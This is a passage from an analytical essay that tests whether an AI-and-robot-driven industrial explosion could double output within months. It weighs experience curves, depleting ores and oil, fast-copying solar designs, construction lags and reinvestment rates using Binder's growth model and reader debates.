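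Old industries also have a lot of past production, so their cumulative production takes longer to double. A steel industry that has grown by 3 per cent a year for a long time has already made about 33 times its present yearly output. If output then starts doubling every year, cumulative production takes 4.6 years to double for the first time, and output is by then 24 times higher. If the cost of steel halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, the first halving would take about seven years, rather than the three it would take if cumulative production doubled every year.

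| How much industry and its experience grow | Final doubling time, three doublings per halving | Final doubling time, five doublings per halving |
|---|---|---|
| Nine orders of magnitude, starting from today's humanoids | 9 hours | 6 days |
| Three to four orders, with experience growing as fast as output | 2–5 weeks | 2–3 months |
| Three to four orders, counting past output as experience | 2½–4½ months | 4–6 months |

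The last row is another rough calculation that assumes past growth of 3 per cent a year and an initial doubling time of one year. It may be too pessimistic, because firms have forgotten some of what they learned from past production. Even so, it gives doubling times of months. The difference from nine hours comes entirely from how much industry and experience already exist.

Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these with a worse experience curve could hold back growth. In Binder's model, even a very steep experience curve for robots would not make much difference, because robots are already a small part of the capital.

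### Whether AI would learn faster

A reader of Forethought's note objected that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each machine it built. Davidson agreed that it might learn ten times as much per machine, but he expects this to be a one-time gain. Ten times as much experience equals 3.3 doublings. At three doublings per halving of costs, this gain would cut a one-year doubling time to about five and a half months. After that, costs would again take three doublings to halve.

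For AI to stay on a steeper curve, its advantage over people would have to keep growing, from learning ten times as much per machine to a thousand times as much. Davidson saw no reason to expect that. The reader replied that such large gaps do occur. Ancient builders may have needed a thousand failures to make a good rope bridge, while a modern engineer who knows some physics can succeed on the first attempt. Davidson then allowed that AI might discover a better way of doing research, as people did with the scientific method, and that the gain might arrive gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

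A one-time gain seems the safer assumption for heavy industry, because physical limits cap some improvements however much producers learn. According to Binder, the world's best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires, and this ratio has barely changed in decades. The energy needed per tonne can therefore halve at most once more, though engineers could still design machines that use less metal.

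### Why cheaper goods may not mean faster growth

An experience curve measures the whole cost of a product, including wages. Once robots do the work, however, growth depends mainly on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Binder calculated, for several dates since 1947, how fast the American economy could have grown if labour had been free. This maximum growth rate more than halved over those seven decades, although many manufactured goods became far cheaper. Firms had invested in machines that saved labour, so each unit of output needed fewer workers but more capital.

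This is a serious problem for the claim that halving costs doubles the growth rate. Seventy years of falling costs made industry slower at copying itself. Proponents can reply that firms saved labour because labour was expensive, and that if robots were cheap, engineers would try to save capital instead. That is likely, but past experience curves would then be weak evidence of how quickly they would succeed.

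Construction has a worse productivity record than most manufacturing. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that productivity in American construction was lower in 2020 than in 1970. Construction is also the largest sector in Binder's fastest-growing economy. His calculation already assumes current construction methods, so stagnation alone would not lengthen his doubling time, but it would limit how far that time could fall. Structures are about half of that economy's capital. If their cost never changed and all other capital became free, a doubling time of ten and a half months could fall only to about five. This assumption is harsh, since cheaper steel and cranes would make buildings cheaper too. Robot crews might also raise construction productivity, especially if they could build the same factory thousands of times.

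Lower costs also shorten the doubling time less if building and commissioning take as long as before. The table starts from Binder's emergency case and assumes costs halve every three doublings.

| Growth of industry so far | Doubling time with no delays | With a delay that halves along with costs | With a constant six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months | 14 months | 14 months |
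| 8-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 64-fold | 2.4 months | 3.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 512-fold | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 4,096-fold | 0.6 months | 0.8 months | 2.7 months |

If factories always take the same time to build, growth still accelerates, but a 4,096-fold expansion shortens the doubling time only about fivefold. The acceleration argument therefore depends on factories becoming quicker to build as well as cheaper. Learning would bring some of this improvement, but concrete and furnace linings would still need time to set.

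### Poorer ores and less oil

As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal or barrel of oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates growth rates for several such increases in the emergency case. The table shows these rates as doubling times.

| Capital needed per unit of mining output | All mining | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
|---|---|---|---|
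| As now | 10.5 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 11 months | 10.6 months |
| 5 times as much | 17 months | 14 months | 10.7 months |
| 10 times as much | 26 months | 20 months | 10.8 months |
| 20 times as much | 50 months | 36 months | 11 months |

Metals matter little because mining uses a small share of all capital. Copper is the most important constraint among the common metals. Average copper ore contained about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. When ore is half as rich, a mine must dig and crush about twice as much rock for the same copper. Binder estimates that in an economy five times the present size, miners would work ore with 0.25 per cent copper and need twice as much capital per tonne. At ten times the size, the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent.

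In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed that in rock containing less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains that a mill can sort out. Extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors, although the wires would be thicker and the motors about a third larger.

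Binder's estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times the present size, a little over three doublings, but the acceleration argument covers at least ten doublings. If iron mining grew a thousandfold, it would use up the known ore resources of roughly 800 billion tonnes in about four months. Industry would then have to use ordinary rock, which is about 5 per cent iron, compared with 30 to 65 per cent in today's ores. Even so, mining might not slow growth much. If iron and similar ores needed ten times as much mining capital, the doubling time would be less than 12 months on Binder's figures. Those figures cover only the mines, so processing such poor rock could cost more than they suggest.

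Oil is much harder to stretch. Binder estimates that a single doubling of the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion remaining recoverable barrels. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

Industry would therefore have to run mainly on electricity from other sources after the first few doublings. In Binder's model, this lengthens the doubling time to 17 or 18 months. With solar power but no batteries, doubling would take about 12 months, so batteries cause most of the slowdown in the solar case.

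Electrification slows growth only once, unlike declining ore quality. If costs halve with every three doublings of experience, general cost reductions would make up for electrification after about two doublings. Solar power and batteries should also keep getting cheaper, while oil gets more expensive as it is used up. But if solar and battery costs fall with time rather than with production, an industry that doubles every year might run short of oil before it had a cheap replacement.

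Forethought's general reply is that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people find new deposits, use less, or switch to something else. This is a good argument against predicting that growth will stop, but a weaker one about how fast it can go. At 3 per cent a year, people have 230 years to find substitutes while the economy grows a thousandfold, whereas an industrial explosion would leave them perhaps ten.

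### Older methods and lighter solar panels

Binder also estimates how much faster industry could grow with older production methods, which needed less machinery. He could compare only 97 of his 398 industries with their older versions. When he uses only goods he can compare in tonnes, kilowatt-hours or similar units, and leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, growth rises to 1.12 a year, which means doubling in about seven and a half months. His wider comparisons give faster growth but are less reliable because they depend on price adjustments. In either case, the gain comes once, from choosing better among known methods, and would not make each later doubling shorter than the last.

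To assess whether growth can keep accelerating, Binder looks at energy, the sector that limits growth most in his electrified economy. A power system cannot multiply faster than it generates the energy needed to build another one. Present solar farms take about 1.6 years to generate that energy when he counts all the equipment used to produce them, whereas machine-tool makers need about a month to replace their own equipment.

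He then designs a solar system for fast copying. Robots would unroll a thin plastic film over the ground and staple it down. The film would contain two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material, and would last only a year, compared with 25 years for the glass panels it replaces. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Adding the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a doubling time of 16 days. His other versions, some without batteries or long power lines, have doubling times between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each step.

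These figures depend on technology unproven at this scale. No one mass-produces the double-layer perovskite cells, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, not a year. The film would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium once the system reached about five times present world energy use. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium. Still, the design makes doubling in weeks more credible for energy, because most of the improvement comes from using less material and accepting a short life. It also counts against the nine-hour figure, at least for an economy that runs on solar power and long power lines.

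Faster energy production would not speed up the rest of industry by the same amount. In the version of Binder's model that still uses fossil fuels but no longer builds offices, making all energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth, so engineers would have to redesign them as thoroughly as the solar panels. Binder expects robots, vehicles and chips to be harder to speed up because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he has not made a comparable design for any of them.

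## Which objections slow the growth and which could stop it

An objection that delays the first robot factory by a year costs much less than one that delays every later factory by a year. Sceptics often list both together, along with limits that could end the growth altogether. The growth formula helps to separate them. With a delay included, it is

**g × e^(gL) = s × u × a − d**

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, *s* the reinvested share of output, *d* the rate of wear and *L* the lag in years. A unit of capital could produce *a* times its value in a year, but it produces only the fraction *u* of that.

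| Objection | Effect on growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns that stop plants, and low yield | Divides output (lower u) | Idle machines and scrapped parts tie up capital without adding to it |
| Wear | Subtracts from growth (higher d) | A given share of the stock needs replacing each year, whatever its size |
| Construction, ramp-up and tests at every plant | Adds delay (higher L) | Each new generation of plants waits as long as the last |
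| Consumption | Lowers the reinvested share (s) | Output that people consume builds no machines |
| Poorer ores | Lowers output per unit of capital (a) as industry grows | Each further tonne of metal takes more equipment |
| Know-how that AI learns once, and slow adoption | Postpones the start | The wait comes once, and later doublings take as long as before |
| Tasks that stay human | Caps the level | Extra machines stand idle once nobody is free to do the remaining tasks |
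| Energy | Caps the level | The Earth can supply only so much power, though the cap is very high |

Breakdowns, wear, delays and consumption slow growth, but it stays exponential as long as reinvested output exceeds wear. Poorer ores are a greater threat to growth in the long run, because output per unit of capital keeps falling as industry expands.

Chipmaking could belong in more than one row. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (djbinder) distinguished how fast industry could grow with today's equipment from how fast it could grow once it had the right mix. A reader answered that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, even if they weren't at the first. Binder's distinction accounts for a shortage at the start, which only delays growth, but not for chipmaking being too complex to expand quickly even with more money. In that case, everything that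 needs chips could grow only as fast as chipmaking does.

Another reader dismissed Forethought's note for ignoring Amdahl's law, the computing version of the weak-link argument. The reader expected the prices of energy and raw materials to soar as robot factories used more of them. This seems wrong for steel and electricity, because high prices would encourage owners to have robots build more steelworks and power stations. It is right for anything that robots can't make more of, such as land. Forethought replied that shortages have never capped growth, but one reader objected that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed.

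Slower growth gives more time to remove a limit before the industry reaches it. If the tasks that still need humans limit growth to twentyfold, an industry that doubles every 1.2 years reaches that limit in about five years. One that doubles every five years takes more than twenty, and AI may have learned those tasks by then.

### Four slowdowns at once

Each slowdown on its own still leaves growth very fast. In Binder's emergency case, the doubling time is 10.5 months. It rises to over 14 months if plants sit idle a quarter of the time, to 13 months if wear triples, and to just under two years with a two-year lag. The next table combines several slowdowns, adding one assumption at a time.

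| Assumption added | s × u × a − d | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's emergency case | 0.87 − 0.08 = 0.79 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Plants produce a quarter less | 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57 | 0.57 | 14.5 months |
| Wear doubles | 0.65 − 0.16 = 0.49 | 0.49 | 17 months |
| New capital has a two-year lag | 0.49 | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| People consume half of output | 0.33 − 0.16 = 0.17 | 0.13 | 5.4 years |

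Cutting output by a quarter is equivalent to running plants for roughly their current hours. A two-year lag would fit an economy where every plant took two years to build, six months to commission and another year to ramp up. The calculation also assumes that robots do every task, that industry already has the right mix of equipment, and that technology, ores and energy costs don't change.

As before, the lag applies only to expansion. If it applied to replacement machines too, the final doubling time would be 6.6 years. The calculation also counts a little of the delay twice, which makes the doubling time slightly too long, because Binder's capital figures already include the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates. At 5 per cent interest, a two-year lag adds about a tenth to the measured capital.

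Together, the four slowdowns cut growth by a factor of 6.1, less than the 7.2 obtained by multiplying their separate factors of 1.4, 1.1, 2.1 and 2.2. The difference arises because the lag has less effect when growth is already slower. On its own, a two-year lag cuts growth sharply because the stock would otherwise have grown almost fivefold in that time. Once the other changes have brought growth down to 0.17, the stock would grow by only two-fifths in two years, so the same lag cuts growth by less than a quarter.

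Together, lower output, wear and consumption slow growth by a factor of 4.8. This is more than the 3.4 you get by multiplying their separate factors, because worn-out equipment has to be replaced from a much smaller amount of reinvested output.

Binder combines some of the slowdowns in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts from today's economy and assumes that plants run at emergency hours, people save 30 per cent of output, and new capital takes a year to start work. Energy production then doubles within seven years, and the second doubling comes after year ten. He finds it hard to see the first doubling taking much longer without "very long construction lags or very low savings rates". His combination leaves out extra breakdowns and wear, which matter most when saving is low.

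### The distance to ordinary growth

At 3 per cent a year, an economy doubles every 23 years. In Binder's emergency case, with delays and more expensive energy included, it doubles every 1.2 years, which is about 19 times as fast. Halving that growth rate four times would reduce it only 16-fold, so a sceptic who expects today's growth to continue needs objections that halve it more than four times. The combined slowdowns amount to fewer than three halvings and leave the economy growing at more than four times the 3 per cent rate.

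Binder claims that no combination of resource constraints and construction lags can close the gap, and his figures support this. If all mining needed 20 times as much capital, growth in the emergency case would fall to 0.17 a year. Adding a two-year lag would lengthen the doubling time to about 5.4 years, the same as in the combined case.

Low reinvestment can stop the growth. If output per machine, wear and the lag stay as they are in the combined case, but people reinvest 29 per cent of output instead of half, growth falls to 3 per cent. It stops when reinvestment falls to just below 25 per cent. Rich economies reinvest about a fifth of output, so a sceptic can accept full automation and still predict slow growth. But owners would then be passing up investments that return about 28 per cent a year, and it is hard to believe that all of them would do so for long.

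It would also be a coincidence if growth settled near 3 per cent. A few percentage points of reinvestment separate 3 per cent growth from none, and nothing in the formula keeps an economy inside that narrow range. Growth is steadier today because machines need workers, and the number and skill of workers change slowly. The claim that some task will still require people is therefore a better argument for decades of ordinary growth than a long list of things that would slow growth.

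### When slowdowns share a cause

The sceptics' best answer is that several things may go wrong together. If robots never learned what an experienced maintenance technician knows, they would miss the sound of a failing bearing. Plants would stop more often, and machines would wear out sooner because the bearing would damage the shaft it supports. New production lines would take longer to start because the robots couldn't tell why they jammed. If people had to stay on to fix these problems, the supply of technicians would also limit growth.

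A common cause changes the chance of getting several bad numbers at once, but not the formula's answer for those numbers. Suppose people consume half of output, plants produce only half as much as Binder assumes, and wear triples. Reinvested output is then 0.22 of the capital stock a year and wear is 0.24, so the stock shrinks by about 2 per cent a year. With either the lower output or the faster wear, but not both, and no lag, the stock would still double in about five years or less.

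If each problem has a one-in-five chance of being that severe and the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 25. If the same missing know-how causes both, that chance could be as high as one in five. This matters more than adding a year to the doubling time, because a shrinking stock never doubles. Owners could still stop the decline in this example by reinvesting more than 55 per cent of output.

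They might choose to reinvest less instead. The standard economic rule that Binder uses for consumption is

**growth = (r − ρ) ÷ θ**

where r is the return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 0.10 and θ to 1.5 closely reproduces his published figures. With a return of 0.79, the economy grows at 0.46 a year. With 0.28, the return after the first three slowdowns in the combined case, it grows at only 0.12. At 0.10 growth stops, even though the machines could still expand by 10 per cent a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder himself says that ρ could be large enough to matter if people feared a catastrophe or political upheaval.

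A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, listed several things that had to go right: AI investment must not collapse before it pays off, shortages of chips and power must not hold back computing for years, and robots must become reliable enough to build mines, power plants and chip factories. The commenter pointed out that these conditions depend on one another, since the robots are supposed to build the infrastructure for the computing that drives further AI progress.

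A reply on the project's behalf accepted that shortages would slow growth, but not enough to prevent the growth in the scenario. It also used the correlation to argue that growth would be fast, on the grounds that anyone who thinks AI companies are close to automating AI research should also expect them to be close to having robots that can build and run factories.

Correlation makes both good and bad outcomes more likely. If two problems each have a one-in-five chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding both is 64 per cent when they are independent and 80 per cent when they always occur together. The reply explains less well why AI research and factory work should be linked so closely. Another commenter, who had spent a lot of time in industrial settings, rejected that link. The commenter wrote that many basic factory jobs need a specialist, and that even folding sheet metal is "brutally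 difficult" for machine learning. The commenter expects that a large industrial robotics company founded now would take until about 2040 to mature.

That is one person's experience, and it is mainly evidence that growth would start late. A company may need 14 years to develop its first good robot factory but much less time to build the hundredth. Still, the point about specialists is a reason to doubt that AI able to do research could automatically run a metal shop.

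If one missing ability causes several slowdowns, acquiring it would remove them all. With all output reinvested, the first three slowdowns in the combined case lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 months to 2.5 years. If missing know-how caused all three, an AI that acquired it could reverse the whole increase. Binder, writing as djbinder, makes a similar argument about computing. He concedes that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, but he expects the cost of running AI to fall too quickly for this to last. The sceptics' argument from a shared cause therefore depends heavily on how long that cause lasts.

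### What a factor of three changes

A doubling time of three years instead of one would matter a great deal for some purposes and very little for others. The table compares both doubling times with ordinary growth, leaving out the time rapid growth takes to start.

| | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 years | Growth of 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a country with a two-year head start, relative to its rival | 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.06 times |
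| Growth during the three years a law takes to come into force | 8-fold | 2-fold | 9 per cent |
| Time to grow tenfold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 77 years |
| Time to grow a thousandfold | 10 years | 30 years | 230 years |

Speed matters most clearly when a rival has a head start. If industry doubles every year, a country that starts a year late faces a rival with twice its output. If it doubles every three years, the country would have to start three years late to be that far behind. Forethought's podcast discusses the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This would make even a short head start decisive, but it assumes that more output brings better technology. Binder's calculation instead assumes that the economy only builds more of the equipment that existed in 2017.

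Slower growth would also reduce the pressure to reinvest. Binder compares two equal countries that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. If growth were a third as fast, that gap would take more than five years to open. A government that would take five years to fall far behind has less reason to hold down its citizens' consumption, so a physical slowdown could lead it to reinvest less, which would slow growth further.

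Slower growth would also give governments more time to respond. If a safety law takes three years to come into force, industry grows eightfold in that time if it doubles every year, but only twofold if it doubles every three years. Treaties would be easier to keep because other countries would have longer to notice a violation and react. Binder argues that even if the United States and China agreed not to build an automated economy, they would have to stop every other country from building one. After six years, a country that broke the agreement would have 64 times its original output with yearly doublings, but four times with three-year doublings.

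Slowing AI down would not necessarily slow industry as much. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the negotiated slowdown in *AI 2040* would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which presumably means that the economy doubles. Only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Policies that delay superintelligence could therefore still leave governments very little time to adapt to industrial growth.

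A threefold slowdown matters less for long-run material wealth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every three years, it would grow tenfold in ten years, compared with more than 70 at today's pace. The wait would matter to people who are poor now, but if owners shared the output, most people would live to see the change with or without the slowdown.

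Some political effects depend more on what machines can do than on how fast they multiply. Binder argues that governments have had to take account of their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this need, as oil wealth already does for some rulers. Slower growth would keep people useful for longer, but it would not restore their bargaining power after full automation.

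Some dangers don't depend on industrial growth. In their essay on AI futurism for Epoch AI's newsletter, JS Denain and Anson Ho point out that the arrival of a particular technology, such as a new bioweapon, may have little to do with GDP. If a weapon needs only a laboratory and a few skilled workers, whether steel output doubles in one year or three makes hardly any difference.
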